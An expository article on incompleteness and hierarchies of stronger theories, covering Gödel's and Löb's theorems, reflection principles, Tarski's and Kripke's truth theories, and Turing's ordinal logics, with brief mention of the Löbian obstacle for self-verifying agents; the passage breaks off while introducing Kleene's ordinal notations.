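# Hierarchies of stronger logical systems as an answer to incompleteness, and their use for self-verifying agents

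## What a formal system cannot prove about itself

A formal system, or theory, consists of axioms and rules of inference precise enough that a machine can check whether a given text is a proof. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel published two theorems about the limits of such systems. According to the first incompleteness theorem, any consistent system that contains a modest amount of arithmetic can neither prove nor disprove some arithmetical sentences. According to the second, such a system cannot prove its own consistency, meaning its freedom from contradiction. A stronger system can prove the original system's consistency, but it cannot prove its own. Adding ever stronger systems produces a hierarchy in which each system can prove the consistency of those below it.

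The two classical hierarchies date from the 1930s. Alfred Tarski arranged languages in levels, each defining truth for the one beneath it. Alan Turing extended theories through transfinitely many stages by adding axioms about their reliability. The theorems behind these hierarchies have since become a concern in research on artificial agents, because an agent that reasons formally about its own reasoning, or about a successor it intends to build, faces limits like those on what a theory can prove about itself. All of this work relies on a few results about arithmetic.

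### How arithmetic describes proofs

The usual example is Peano arithmetic, or PA. Its language has symbols for zero, successor ("plus one"), addition and multiplication, and its variables range over the natural numbers. A few axioms fix how successor, addition and multiplication behave. PA also has an induction axiom for each formula φ(x), which states that if φ(0) holds and φ(x) implies φ(x+1) for every x, then φ(x) holds for every x. PA therefore has infinitely many axioms, but a mechanical procedure can check whether a given sentence is one of them (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*).

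PA has no variables for sentences or proofs, so to reason in PA about PA, one must first turn sentences into numbers. In *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Principia Mathematica and Related Systems*, Gödel gave each basic sign an odd number (1 for zero, 3 for successor, 5 for "not" and so on) and coded a string of signs as a product of prime powers, with the signs' numbers as exponents. The string S0, which names the number one, becomes 2³ × 3¹ = 24. A proof is a sequence of formulas, so it gets a number in the same way. Other codings work equally well, provided a machine can translate in both directions.

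Let T be any theory that includes PA and has axioms a machine can recognise. A machine can check whether a number y codes a proof in T of the sentence coded by x, and a formula of arithmetic expresses this relation. The provability predicate Prov(x) is the formula "there is a y that codes a proof in T of the sentence coded by x". Logicians write □A for the claim that the code of A satisfies this predicate. If A has a proof in T, then T can prove by calculation that the proof exists. If A has no proof, the search for one never ends, and T may be unable to prove that it never ends.

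Three facts about □, the derivability conditions, carry nearly all the arguments. David Hilbert and Paul Bernays worked with a clumsier set in 1939, and Martin Löb gave the standard one in 1955:

- **D1.** If T proves A, then T proves □A.
- **D2.** T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- **D3.** T proves □A → □□A.

D1 holds because T can check any actual proof line by line. D2 holds because joining a proof of A → B to a proof of A, and adding B as a last line, gives a proof of B. D3 is D1 carried out inside T. It is the most laborious to prove, and the textbook chapter *The Unprovability of Consistency* puts the full argument for PA at about a dozen pages. The three conditions are weak enough that even a formula unrelated to proof, such as "x codes a sentence", satisfies them. A formalised notion of belief can also satisfy them, and the theorems below then hold for beliefs too.

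Missing from the list is the principle one would most like to have, □A → A: if T proves A, then A.

### Gödel's second theorem

Let ⊥ be a fixed absurdity such as 0 = 1. The consistency statement Con(T) is the sentence ¬□⊥. Gödel's second theorem states that if T is consistent, T does not prove Con(T).

Gödel's own argument also needs the diagonal lemma, which says that for any formula F(x), a machine can construct a sentence D such that T proves D is equivalent to F applied to the code of D. Taking F(x) to be "x is not provable" gives a sentence G such that T proves G ↔ ¬□G. If T proved G, it would prove □G by D1 and ¬□G by the equivalence, so it would be inconsistent. This argument uses only elementary reasoning about proofs, so it can be carried out in T. T therefore proves Con(T) → ¬□G, and hence Con(T) → G. If T also proved Con(T), it would prove G, which a consistent T cannot do.

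Gödel's second incompleteness theorem matters because it also rules out proving a theory's consistency from weaker assumptions. A theory's proof of its own consistency would have been poor evidence anyway, since an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including the one that asserts its consistency. Hilbert had hoped to justify the mathematics of the infinite by proving its consistency in a much weaker, "finitary" theory of symbols. But if ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, cannot prove Con(ZFC), then nothing weaker than ZFC can prove it either. Gödel at first wrote that there might be finitary proofs that his system could not express. Logicians now generally agree that Hilbert's programme failed, as Walsh (2021) reports in *On the Hierarchy of Natural Theories*.

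The second theorem also depends on which formula expresses consistency. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser defined a modified provability predicate that counts a proof of A only if no proof of not-A has a smaller code. For a consistent theory T, this predicate picks out the same sentences as the ordinary one, but T proves the "consistency" statement built from it. This is not a useful way around the theorem, because even an inconsistent T would prove that statement. The example does show that the theorem needs the derivability conditions, which Rosser's predicate does not fully satisfy, and that two formulas true of the same numbers can differ in what T proves about them.

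### Löb's theorem

In 1952 Leon Henkin asked about the opposite of Gödel's sentence: a sentence H that T proves equivalent to □H. Is H provable? Löb (1955), in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, showed that it is, and at the suggestion of a referee stated the result in a more general form. (The referee was Henkin, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.)

**Löb's theorem.** If T proves □A → A, then T proves A.

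For the proof, assume that T proves □A → A. The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence S that T proves equivalent to "if S is provable, then A". T then proves each of these lines:

1. S ↔ (□S → A), by the diagonal lemma
2. S → (□S → A), from 1
3. □(S → (□S → A)), from 2 by D1
4. □S → □(□S → A), from 3 by D2
5. □S → (□□S → □A), from 4 by D2
6. □S → □□S, by D3
7. □S → □A, from 5 and 6
8. □A → A, the assumption
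9. □S → A, from 7 and 8
10. S, from 1 and 9
11. □S, from 10 by D1
12. A, from 9 and 11

The first seven lines hold for any A, and the assumption is used only at line 8. Löb's note gives an ordinary-language version of the same argument. Let B be "If this sentence is true, then so is A". If B is true, then A is true. That conditional is B itself, so B is true, and therefore A is true, whatever A is. This is a paradox because ordinary language always allows the step from "A is true" to A. The corresponding step in arithmetic, from "A is provable" to A, is not always available in T, so the argument yields a theorem instead, which is that T proves A if T proves that step.

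T proves "if T proves A, then A" only for those A that T proves anyway. For an open conjecture, T therefore gives no advance assurance that a proof of it in T would be correct. This limitation is the source of the "Löbian obstacle", a name that Ahrenbach's *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) takes from research on agents that must be confident in their own conclusions.

Gödel's second theorem follows from Löb's theorem. The sentence Con(T) is ¬□⊥, which is logically equivalent to □⊥ → ⊥. If T proves it, then by Löb's theorem, with ⊥ for A, T proves ⊥ and is inconsistent. Löb's theorem can also be derived from Gödel's. Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024), in *Feferman's Completeness Theorem*, observe that Löb's theorem for PA amounts to Gödel's theorem for PA + ¬A. Suppose PA proves □A → A. Then PA + ¬A proves ¬□A, which states that PA does not prove A, or equivalently that PA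 + ¬A is consistent. So PA + ¬A proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem it is therefore inconsistent, which means that PA proves A.

### Truth, soundness and consistency

Provability in T does not behave like truth, and by Tarski's undefinability theorem, a consistent T cannot define truth for its own language either. Suppose the language of T had a formula Tr(x) such that T proved Tr(A) ↔ A for every sentence A (writing Tr(A) for Tr applied to the code of A). By the diagonal lemma, there is a liar sentence L for which T proves L ↔ ¬Tr(L). But T also proves Tr(L) ↔ L, so it proves L ↔ ¬L, which contradicts its consistency. Hence no such formula exists. A similar argument shows that no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic. Tarski concluded that truth for a language (the object language) must be defined in a different language (the metalanguage). Every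 hierarchy of theories has the same split between object theory and metatheory.

Undefinability implies a form of incompleteness. Arithmetic can define the set of sentences T proves but not the set of true sentences, so the two sets differ. If everything T proves is true, then T cannot prove some true sentences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gödel discovered incompleteness this way in 1930, while trying to prove the consistency of analysis. He then worked to remove all mention of truth from the argument, because some philosophers around him in Vienna thought the notion suspect.

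A theory is *sound* if everything it proves is true. Every sound theory is consistent, but a consistent theory can be unsound. The standard example is U = PA + ¬Con(PA), which is PA with the added axiom that PA is inconsistent. If PA is consistent, so is U, because a contradiction in U would amount to a proof of Con(PA) in PA. But U falsely proves that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA. For each particular number, U also proves that *this* number does not code such a proof, yet it never proves an outright contradiction. Gödel had already noted that some consistent systems prove their own inconsistency, and U is one of them.

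If T is consistent, it never proves a false Pi-1 sentence. A Pi-1 sentence, such as "this program never halts", says that every number passes some mechanical check. If the sentence is false, some number fails the check, and T can verify the failure by calculation, so T would be inconsistent if it also proved the sentence. A consistent theory can still prove falsely that a program halts. For example, a program that searches for contradictions in PA runs forever if PA is consistent, but U proves that it halts. Ruling out such errors requires a stronger property, 1-consistency, and further grades (2-consistency and so on) cover sentences with more alternating quantifiers.

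### Adding what the theory lacks

The obvious response to the second theorem is to add Con(T) to T as a new axiom. The resulting theory is strictly stronger, since it proves Con(T) and T does not. If T is sound, Con(T) is true, so the extension is sound too. But T + Con(T) also has mechanically recognisable axioms, so the second theorem applies to it as well, and it does not prove Con(T + Con(T)).

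Soundness matters here because a consistent theory can become inconsistent when its own consistency statement is added. The theory U is consistent, but it includes PA and proves that PA is inconsistent, so it also proves its own inconsistency. U + Con(U) is therefore inconsistent, even though Con(U) is true.

Consistency is also the weakest of three axioms one might add. The ideal would be a single sentence stating that everything T proves is true, but that needs the truth predicate Tarski ruled out. Logicians use lists of axioms in its place, known as reflection principles:

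- **Local reflection, Rfn(T):** for each sentence A, the axiom "if T proves A, then A".
- **Uniform reflection, RFN(T):** for each formula A(x), the axiom "for every number x, if T proves A(x), then A(x)".

Rfn(T) implies Con(T), since A can be ⊥. Con(T) does not imply Rfn(T) when T is sound. Suppose T + Con(T) proved the instance "if T proves ¬Con(T), then ¬Con(T)". Together with Con(T), this instance implies that T does not prove ¬Con(T), which means that T + Con(T) is consistent. T + Con(T) would then prove its own consistency, which is impossible by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. T + Rfn(T) does prove Con(T), and by the same reasoning it proves Con(T + Con(T)), and so on through every finite number of repetitions.

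Uniform reflection, RFN(T), includes local reflection, Rfn(T), and *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* (2023) cites the well-known result that it is properly stronger. The two differ in where the quantifier stands. Suppose T proves each of A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on separately, and also proves that all these proofs exist. Local reflection then gives the individual instances, which T already proves, while uniform reflection gives the general statement that A(x) holds for every x, which T may not prove.

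Adding uniform reflection to a theory can create induction. Primitive recursive arithmetic, PRA, is much weaker than PA and allows induction only for formulas without quantifiers. Georg Kreisel and Azriel Lévy showed in 1968 that PRA plus its uniform reflection principle is exactly PA, a result *Predicativity through transfinite reflection* (2014) uses to argue that reflection principles are natural. Given φ(0) and the step from φ(x) to φ(x+1), we can derive φ(n) by applying the step n times. PRA can prove that such a derivation exists for every n. Uniform reflection then lets us go from "each case is provable" to "each case is true", which is induction for φ.

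### Ordinals and Gentzen's proof

Adding consistency statements need not stop after finitely many rounds. Let T₀ be T, and for each n let Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ + Con(Tₙ). The union of all these theories, called T_ω, also has mechanically recognisable axioms and does not prove its own consistency. Adding Con(T_ω) gives the next theory, T_{ω+1}.

The labels are ordinals, which number the positions in a line that can continue past all the finite positions but in which you can't step backwards forever. After 0, 1, 2, … come ω, ω+1, ω+2, …, and eventually ω·2, ω² and ω^ω. The ordinal ε₀ (epsilon-0) is the first one after all the towers ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω), ….

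*The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) describes every ordinal below ε₀, including the infinite ones, as a finite nested list. For example, () is 0, (()) is 1, (()()) is 2, ((())) is ω and ((())()) is ω+1. Each item in a list is itself a list that stands for some ordinal α, and it adds ω^α to the total. The largest items come first, and a machine can tell which of two lists stands for the larger ordinal. Such a finite description is called an ordinal notation. Because the notations are finite strings, PA can prove statements about them through their codes.

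Transfinite induction up to an ordinal α is the principle that if a property holds at an ordinal whenever it holds at all smaller ones, then it holds at every ordinal below α. For α = ω, this is ordinary induction on the natural numbers. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen used induction up to ε₀ to prove that PA is consistent.

Gentzen assigned every derivation in PA an ordinal below ε₀. He then defined a procedure that removes uses of induction and quantifiers from derivations, lowering the ordinal at each step. Any derivation of a contradiction could always be rewritten as another with a lower ordinal. Repeating this would give an infinite descending sequence of ordinals, which cannot exist, so PA has no derivation of a contradiction. *Goodstein revisited* (2014) objects that this argument is subtler than its common summary, "induction up to ε₀ proves Con(PA)".

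PA can prove all of this except the last premise. *Hilbert's Program and Infinity* (2026) credits Gentzen's 1943 paper with showing that PA proves the conditional "if induction holds up to ε₀, then PA is consistent". By the second incompleteness theorem, PA therefore cannot prove induction up to ε₀. It can prove induction up to ω, ω^ω and every taller finite tower of ω's, but each needs a separate and longer proof. Uniform reflection closes this gap by gathering the separate proofs into one general statement. Kreisel and Lévy found that uniform reflection and induction up to ε₀ are equivalent over PA, so reflection principles and ordinals are two ways of measuring the same extra strength. *A note on fragments of uniform reflection in second order arithmetic* (2022) proves the analogous result for theories that also cover sets of numbers.

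Mathematicians have disagreed about whether Gentzen's proof gives anyone a reason to believe that PA is consistent. *Five Conferences on Undecidability* (2007) repeats a French mathematician's joke that Gentzen proved induction up to ω by means of induction up to ε₀. Kreisel pointed out in reply that PA applies induction to statements of any complexity, while Gentzen's proof needs the longer induction only for statements without quantifiers. The theory that proves Con(PA) therefore lacks PA's full induction, and a person could find its one unusual premise easier to accept than the full induction it gives up. Bourbaki, the French collective of mathematicians, was less impressed, and in a passage quoted in *From Boolean Valued Analysis to Quantum Set Theory* (2021) called the resulting certainty a matter of "personal psychology for each mathematician".

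The theory T + Con(T) adds the consistency of T as an axiom, so it gives someone who doubts T no new reason to trust it. Gödel argued in a 1951 lecture that someone who already accepts T as correct must also accept that T is consistent, and so has mathematical knowledge that T cannot derive. That person then accepts T + Con(T), which cannot prove its own consistency either. Each theory's consistency can be proved one level up, but no level of the hierarchy, finite or transfinite, proves its own. This leaves open whether moving to a stronger system answers incompleteness or only postpones it.

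## The view that truth for one language is defined in a stronger one

Tarski's theorem rules out defining truth for a language within that language, but it may still be definable in a different one. Tarski showed how to define it there and stated what the second language must have that the first lacks. A theory in the second language can often prove that a theory in the first is sound, although this requires more than a definition of truth.

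### Tarski's definition

Tarski (1944), in *The Semantic Conception of Truth*, began by requiring that any definition of truth imply, for example, that the sentence "snow is white" is true if, and only if, snow is white. The general pattern, now called the T-schema, is "X is true if, and only if, p", where a sentence of the language replaces p and a name of that sentence replaces X. A definition is adequate if every equivalence of this form follows from it. Each equivalence is a partial definition of truth, covering a single sentence. A full definition would amount to the conjunction of all of them, but most languages have infinitely many sentences, so it cannot be written out.

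The liar paradox arises in languages that Tarski called semantically closed. Such a language has names for its own sentences, has the word "true" for them, and allows speakers to assert every instance of the T-schema. With the ordinary laws of logic, any such language is inconsistent. Tarski did not seriously consider changing the logic, so he gave up semantically closed languages. A definition of truth therefore needs a separate metalanguage, which must contain (or translate) every sentence of the object language and have a name for each one. Defining truth for the metalanguage makes it the object language of a further metalanguage, and so on.

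The definition is recursive. It starts with the simplest expressions and defines each compound case in terms of its parts. But the parts of a sentence are not always sentences. "Every x is greater than 0 or equal to 0" contains "x is greater than 0", which is neither true nor false until x stands for something. Tarski therefore defined a broader notion, satisfaction, which relates objects to expressions with free variables. The number 3 satisfies "x is greater than 0". Objects satisfy "A or B" if they satisfy A or satisfy B, and there are similar clauses for the other connectives and the quantifiers. A sentence has no free variables, so either all objects satisfy it or none do, and it is true if all do. In arithmetic one can skip satisfaction, because every number has a numeral. "For every x, A(x)" is true if A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on are all true.

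So far the definition explains "true" for long sentences by using "true" for shorter ones. To eliminate the word, one can say that a sentence is true if it belongs to some set of sentences that obeys all the clauses up to that sentence's complexity. This requires a stronger metalanguage, because sentences of arithmetic are coded as numbers, so the definition needs variables for sets of numbers, and PA has variables only for numbers. In general, Tarski required the metalanguage to be "essentially richer" than the object language, which for languages built on the theory of types means having variables of a higher type. He held this condition to be both necessary and sufficient for defining truth. If it fails, one can usually translate the metalanguage into the object language, and the liar paradox returns.

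PA can define truth for part of its own language. For any fixed limit on quantifier complexity, some arithmetical formula picks out the true sentences within that limit. But the formula gets more complex as the limit rises, and no single formula works for every sentence.

### Proving that every theorem of PA is true

Tarski also allowed adding "true" to the language as an undefined word and giving axioms for it. The obvious axioms are the instances of the T-schema, but Tarski rejected a theory with only these axioms because it "would lack the most important and most fruitful general theorems" (quoted in Halbach 2015, *Classical compositional truth*). For example, such a theory proves of each particular sentence that either it or its negation is true, but it does not prove that this holds for all sentences. It also proves no new arithmetic, because any one proof uses only finitely many instances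 of the schema, and PA can already define a predicate that satisfies those.

Logicians therefore turned the clauses of Tarski's definition into axioms. The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Axiomatic Theories of Truth* (2005) adds a new predicate Tr to the language of PA, with six axioms about arithmetical sentences:

1. An atomic sentence is true if and only if calculation verifies it.
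2. ¬A is true if and only if A is not true.
3. A ∧ B is true if and only if A and B are both true.
4. A ∨ B is true if and only if at least one of A and B is true.
5. ∀x A(x) is true if and only if A(n) is true for every number n.
6. ∃x A(x) is true if and only if A(n) is true for some number n.

Each axiom is one sentence that covers all arithmetical A and B. This theory is called CT⁻, for "compositional truth". The minus sign means that the induction axioms of PA apply only to formulas without Tr. Extending induction to formulas that contain Tr gives the stronger theory CT.

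CT proves that every theorem of PA is true. The proof first shows that the axioms are true and then that the rules of inference preserve truth. (A line with free variables counts as true if all its numerical instances are.)

- **The basic axioms.** PA has finitely many axioms about successor, addition and multiplication. CT proves the T-schema equivalence for each of them and has each as an axiom, so it proves that they are true.
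- **The induction axioms.** There are infinitely many of these, so the proof has to treat them together. Take any formula φ(x). By the six axioms, the induction axiom for φ is true if the following holds: if φ(0) is true, and the truth of φ(x) implies the truth of φ(x+1) for every x, then φ(x) is true for every x. This is induction for the property "φ(x) is true", which contains Tr.
- **The rules.** If A and A → B are true, the axioms for the connectives imply that B is true. The axiom for ∀ does the same for the rule that introduces a universal quantifier. The axioms of pure logic are true by similar reasoning.
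- **The proof as a whole.** Suppose all lines before line n of a proof in PA are true. Line n is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule, so it is true too. By induction on n, every line is true. The property "every line up to n is true" also contains Tr.

The conclusion, "everything PA proves is true", is called global reflection. The local and uniform reflection principles approximate this single sentence with infinite lists of axioms. Since 0 = 1 is not true, CT also proves Con(PA).

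The argument uses induction for formulas containing Tr to show that the induction axioms are true and to pass from line to line of a proof. Without this induction, the argument fails and no other can replace it. Henryk Kotlarski, Stanisław Krajewski and Alistair Lachlan proved in 1981 that CT⁻ is conservative over PA, which means that every arithmetical sentence provable in CT⁻ is already provable in PA. Their proof used models, and the first proofs by elementary, finitary means appeared only in 2015, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

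PA has nonstandard models, which contain extra "numbers" larger than all the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2, …. If a is such a number, the model also contains a "sentence" 0 ≠ 0 ∨ (0 ≠ 0 ∨ (… )) with a disjuncts. In some models of CT⁻ this sentence counts as true, although every disjunct is false. By the axiom for ∨, the sentence with a − 1 disjuncts must then also be true, and so must the one with a − 2. Subtracting one at a time never reaches an ordinary number, so no contradiction appears. Induction on the number of disjuncts would rule this out, but CT⁻ lacks induction for formulas containing Tr.

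Set theory has a similar case, in which the metalanguage is rich enough to define truth but its theory is too weak to prove soundness. Gödel–Bernays class theory, GB, adds variables for classes (collections of sets) to ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice. *The Mostowski Bridge* (Enayat, 2025) recounts that Andrzej Mostowski showed in 1950 that GB can define a truth predicate for the language of ZF and prove every instance of the T-schema for it. Yet GB is conservative over ZF and so cannot prove that ZF is consistent. GB can prove that a class of truths exists for formulas of depth 0, and that if one exists for depth k, one exists for depth k + 1. But it lacks the induction axiom needed to conclude that one exists for every depth. GB cannot even prove that all the axioms of ZF are true in Mostowski's sense.

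### How much arithmetic the truth axioms add

Over PA, the two uses of induction do not contribute equally. Adding the single sentence "all induction axioms of PA are true" to CT⁻ still yields no new arithmetical theorems. Cezary Cieśliński observed in 2010 that adding "whatever follows by logic from true sentences is true" instead makes CT⁻ much stronger. As in Kreisel and Lévy's result about PRA, each φ(n) follows by logic, step by step, from the premises of induction, so the induction axioms are true, and global reflection follows.

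All this needs only a small part of CT's induction. CT₀ is CT⁻ plus induction for formulas whose quantifiers are all bounded, and it is equivalent to CT⁻ plus global reflection. *Local collection scheme and end-extensions of models of compositional truth* (2020) gives another equivalent axiom, local induction, which allows full induction only for truth restricted to sentences below some bound. This is enough to prove consistency, because any supposed proof of a contradiction is finite, so all its sentences lie below some bound. Adding to CT⁻ the principle that every true disjunction, whatever its length, has a true disjunct also gives a theory equivalent to CT₀. This principle fails in the model described above. The converse principle, that a disjunction with a true disjunct is true, adds no new theorems of arithmetic to CT⁻.

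The Tarski boundary separates truth theories that prove new arithmetical theorems from those that do not. Wcisło and Łełyk survey the results about it. Logicians can construct artificial theories that prove new arithmetical theorems and are weaker than CT₀, but no natural example is known.

Kotlarski's theorem of 1986 measures the strength of CT₀ by the reflection principles of arithmetic. The first round of reflection adds uniform reflection for PA to PA, and each later round adds uniform reflection for the theory that the previous round produced. The theorem states that CT⁻ plus global reflection proves exactly the arithmetical sentences provable after some finite number of rounds. Logicians call all the finite rounds together ω iterations of uniform reflection. The first round gives induction up to the ordinal ε₀, and later rounds give it up to ε₁, ε₂ and so on, where each is the next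 ordinal κ with ω^κ = κ. The limit of these ordinals is ε_ω.

A single axiom yields all the finite rounds as follows. Suppose PA proves A(x) for some number x. By global reflection A(x) is true, so by the T-schema, A(x). This gives uniform reflection for PA. The same reasoning for an arbitrary formula shows that all the uniform reflection axioms for PA are true. Adding them to PA therefore gives a theory with only true axioms, so all its theorems are true, which gives uniform reflection for the extended theory, and so on. To go beyond the finite rounds, we would have to prove by induction on n that all theorems of the nth theory are true. That statement quantifies over all sentences without a bound, and CT₀ does not have induction for it.

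The harder half of Kotlarski's theorem is that CT₀ proves no other arithmetical sentences. Lev Beklemishev and Fedor Pakhomov proved this differently in *Reflection algebras and conservation results for theories of iterated truth* (2019), by comparing reflection principles of different quantifier complexity. Kotlarski had also claimed that bounded induction for Tr implies global reflection, and logicians accepted this for about 25 years. Around 2012, Albert Visser and Richard Heck independently found a gap in the proof. According to *Notes on bounded induction for the compositional truth predicate* (2017), it was then unclear whether the claim was true. That paper showed that a version of CT₀ proves new arithmetical sentences, and Mateusz Łełyk published a proof of the full claim in 2023.

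In *Tarskian Truth Theories over Set Theory*, Enayat (2026) proved the analogue of Kotlarski's theorem for set theory. Adding the compositional axioms and the sentence "all theorems of ZFC are true" to ZFC gives a theory that proves exactly the set-theoretic sentences provable with some finite number of rounds of reflection over ZFC. The sources of strength differ from those in arithmetic. Over ZF, adding either "logic preserves truth" or "all axioms of ZF are true" to the compositional axioms proves nothing new about sets, but adding both proves that ZF is consistent. The first addition does not imply the second, because the stepwise derivation that works for arithmetic's induction axioms has no counterpart for ZF's replacement axioms.

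### Truth predicates stacked along the ordinals

CT's truth predicate, now called Tr₀, applies only to sentences of arithmetic. To discuss truth for CT's own sentences, one adds a second predicate, Tr₁, which applies to sentences that may contain Tr₀. Tr₂ then applies to sentences that may contain Tr₀ and Tr₁. With full induction for each new predicate, the soundness proof works at every level, so each theory proves that all theorems of the one below are true.

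A speaker needs a truth predicate above every finite level, Tr_ω, to say that all the sentences in this series are true: "snow is white", "'snow is white' is true", "'"snow is white" is true' is true", and so on. Kripke (1975), in *Outline of a Theory of Truth*, complained that the existing literature defined Tarski's hierarchy only for finite levels. Later work over PA labels the predicates with ordinal notations, or uses one predicate Tr(α, A), which means that A is true at level α. The axioms for level α are the compositional ones, applied to sentences that mention only lower levels.

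Each truth predicate in the hierarchy can replace a layer of sets. Instead of saying that a number n belongs to the set of all x such that φ(x), one can say that φ(n) is true. CT therefore proves the same arithmetic as ACA, a theory of numbers and sets of numbers in which any formula that does not quantify over sets defines a set. Stacked truth predicates correspond in the same way to ramified analysis, where each layer of sets may be defined in terms of the earlier layers. Stacking truth predicates might make explicit everything that someone who accepts PA is committed to, but in 1991 Solomon Feferman proposed using a single truth predicate instead. Another alternative, iterating reflection axioms through the ordinals, needs no truth predicate.

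The hierarchy also needs a bottom level. In 1989 Albert Visser studied one that descends without end. It has truth predicates Tr₀, Tr₁, Tr₂ and so on, and each Trₙ obeys the T-schema for sentences whose truth predicates all have numbers higher than n. Adding these axioms to PA gives a theory with no model in which the numbers are just 0, 1, 2 and so on.

### Kripke's objection

English has one word "true", with no subscript to mark its level. A defender of Tarski's hierarchy can answer that speakers attach a level implicitly, through context and intention, but Kripke argued that they cannot. If John Dean, Richard Nixon's White House counsel, says "All of Nixon's utterances about Watergate are false", the level of his statement must be higher than that of any of those utterances for it to cover them all. But Nixon may have said that Dean was lying, or that someone else told the truth about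 Dean, and Dean may not know how high the levels of those utterances are. The right level depends on what Nixon said, so Dean cannot choose it in advance.

Suppose also that Nixon says "Everything Dean says about Watergate is false". Each speaker means to cover the other's statement, but if levels are fixed, at most one can succeed. Yet we can often tell which statement is true. If Dean made even one true statement about Watergate that does not involve truth, then Nixon's statement is false. If everything else Nixon said about Watergate was false too, then Dean's statement is true.

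Kripke's alternative uses a single truth predicate that may apply to sentences containing it. This cannot work in classical logic. *The Central Theorems of Kripke's Theory of Truth* notes that, because of the liar paradox, no set of sentences can be exactly the set that comes out true when "true" stands for that set. Kripke therefore allowed some sentences to have no truth value, using rules from the logician Stephen Kleene. Under these rules, a disjunction is true if one disjunct is true, even if the other has no value, and a universal statement is false if one instance is false.

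At stage 0 of the construction, "true" is undefined for every sentence, but sentences such as "snow is white" already have truth values. At stage 1, "true" applies to the sentences that were true at stage 0 and does not apply to those that were false, so more sentences gain values. Each later stage uses the values from the one before, and a limit stage such as ω combines all earlier stages. Assigning new values never changes existing ones. Because the sentences form a set, there is some ordinal after which no more sentences gain values. At this *fixed point*, "true" applies to exactly the sentences that are true in the language that contains it.

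In this theory, a sentence's level is the first stage at which it gets a truth value. If Dean made a plain true statement and the rest of Nixon's statements were plain falsehoods, Nixon's generalisation becomes false at stage 1 and Dean's becomes true at stage 2. Sentences that get a value in this process are *grounded*. "This sentence is true" is ungrounded, but other starting points lead to some fixed points where it is true and others where it is false. Kripke defined a sentence as "paradoxical" if, like the liar sentence, it has no truth value in any fixed point.

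Kripke's language contains the finite part of Tarski's hierarchy. The predicate "is true and does not involve truth" behaves as the first level, and later levels can be built from it. Feferman's single-predicate theory, KF, axiomatizes Kripke's construction and recovers the levels below ε₀. A rival theory by Harvey Friedman and Michael Sheard keeps the classical rule that exactly one of A and ¬A is true, but it recovers only the finite levels. For some formula φ, it also proves φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on, as well as the statement that φ fails for some number.

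If we add to KF the axiom that a sentence and its negation are never both true, KF proves that the liar sentence is not true. The liar sentence states exactly this, so KF proves the liar sentence while also proving that it is not true, which is odd for a theory of truth. Volker Halbach and Leon Horsten removed this mismatch by using Kleene's logic throughout, but their theory proves less arithmetic than KF. Nik Weaver later tried a self-applicable notion of assertibility in place of truth.

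Defenders of the hierarchy can point to the same gap in Kripke's construction. The liar sentence never becomes true, but a speaker of Kripke's language cannot correctly say "the liar is not true", because that sentence also lacks a truth value. Kripke acknowledged this limit, which follows from the rule that one may deny that a sentence is true only when one may deny the sentence itself. One can say that the liar is not true only in the metalanguage in which Kripke defined the stages. The construction uses set theory, and Kripke noted that all the reasoning could be formalised in a classical metalanguage. By Tarski's theorem, truth for that metalanguage must be defined in a still stronger language.

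## The view that repeated soundness axioms reach every arithmetical truth

Tarski's hierarchy adds new vocabulary at every level. One can also strengthen a theory in its own language by adding a consistency or reflection axiom, then another for the resulting theory, and so on through the transfinite ordinals. Alan Turing studied such sequences in his doctoral thesis, published in 1939. He proved that they are complete for Pi-1 sentences, meaning that the theory at some ordinal proves each true Pi-1 sentence. In 1962 Solomon Feferman proved that if each step adds uniform reflection, the sequences are complete for all of arithmetic. Both results depend heavily on how one describes the ordinals.

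### Turing's programme

Turing's *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* describes mathematical reasoning as a combination of intuition and ingenuity. Intuition means making spontaneous judgments without conscious reasoning, and ingenuity means arranging propositions, and perhaps figures or drawings, so that nobody can seriously doubt the intuitive steps that remain. A formal logic reduces the need for intuition by fixing rules that are always valid, and ingenuity then means choosing which rule to apply. Gödel's theorem shows that a finite number of rules cannot replace intuition entirely, as some people had previously thought possible.

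Turing therefore tried to confine intuition to one kind of step. He assumed an unlimited supply of ingenuity, since a machine can find any proof in a formal system by going through all the proofs in order. The only non-mechanical steps left would be judgments that an expression stands for an ordinal. An *ordinal logic* is a uniform mechanical method that assigns a formal system to each such expression. Turing wanted one that makes clear where a proof uses intuition and puts as little strain on intuition as possible. Most importantly, it had to be beyond reasonable doubt that correct intuitive steps lead to correct results. He rejected his own main example by this last standard because it starts from the system of *Principia Mathematica*, and nobody knew whether all that system's theorems about numbers were true.

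He also hoped to classify theorems by depth, with a theorem counting as deeper if its proof needs a larger ordinal.

The theorems he had in mind are statements that some mechanically checkable property holds of infinitely many numbers. These are equivalent to Pi-2 sentences, which have the form "for every x there is a y such that R(x, y)", where R can be checked mechanically. In *Some Reflections on Alan Turing's Centenary*, Welch gives the example of the twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two.

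### Why a limit stage needs a notation

A progression continues the sequence T₀, T₁, …, T_ω, T_{ω+1} through further ordinals. It starts from T₀ = T, and each T_{α+1} is T_α plus Con(T_α), or plus Rfn(T_α) or RFN(T_α) in other progressions. At a limit ordinal λ such as ω, T_λ is the union of all the earlier theories. This determines the axioms of T_ω but not the sentence Con(T_ω), which requires a formula of arithmetic that picks out those axioms. Choosing the formula amounts to choosing a program that lists the axioms. Infinitely many programs list the same axioms, and each gives its own consistency statement. T may be unable to prove that two of these programs list the same axioms, and then it may also be unable to prove their consistency statements equivalent. Rosser's modified provability predicate exploits a similar inability to prove that two definitions are equivalent.

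The theories therefore have to be attached to descriptions of ordinals, and the standard descriptions are the notations in Stephen Kleene's system O. Each notation is a number:

- 0 is the notation for the ordinal 0.
- If a is a notation for α, then 2^a is a notation for α + 1.
- If a program with code e outputs an endless sequence of notations, each extending the one before, then 3·5^e is a notation for the limit of their ordinals.

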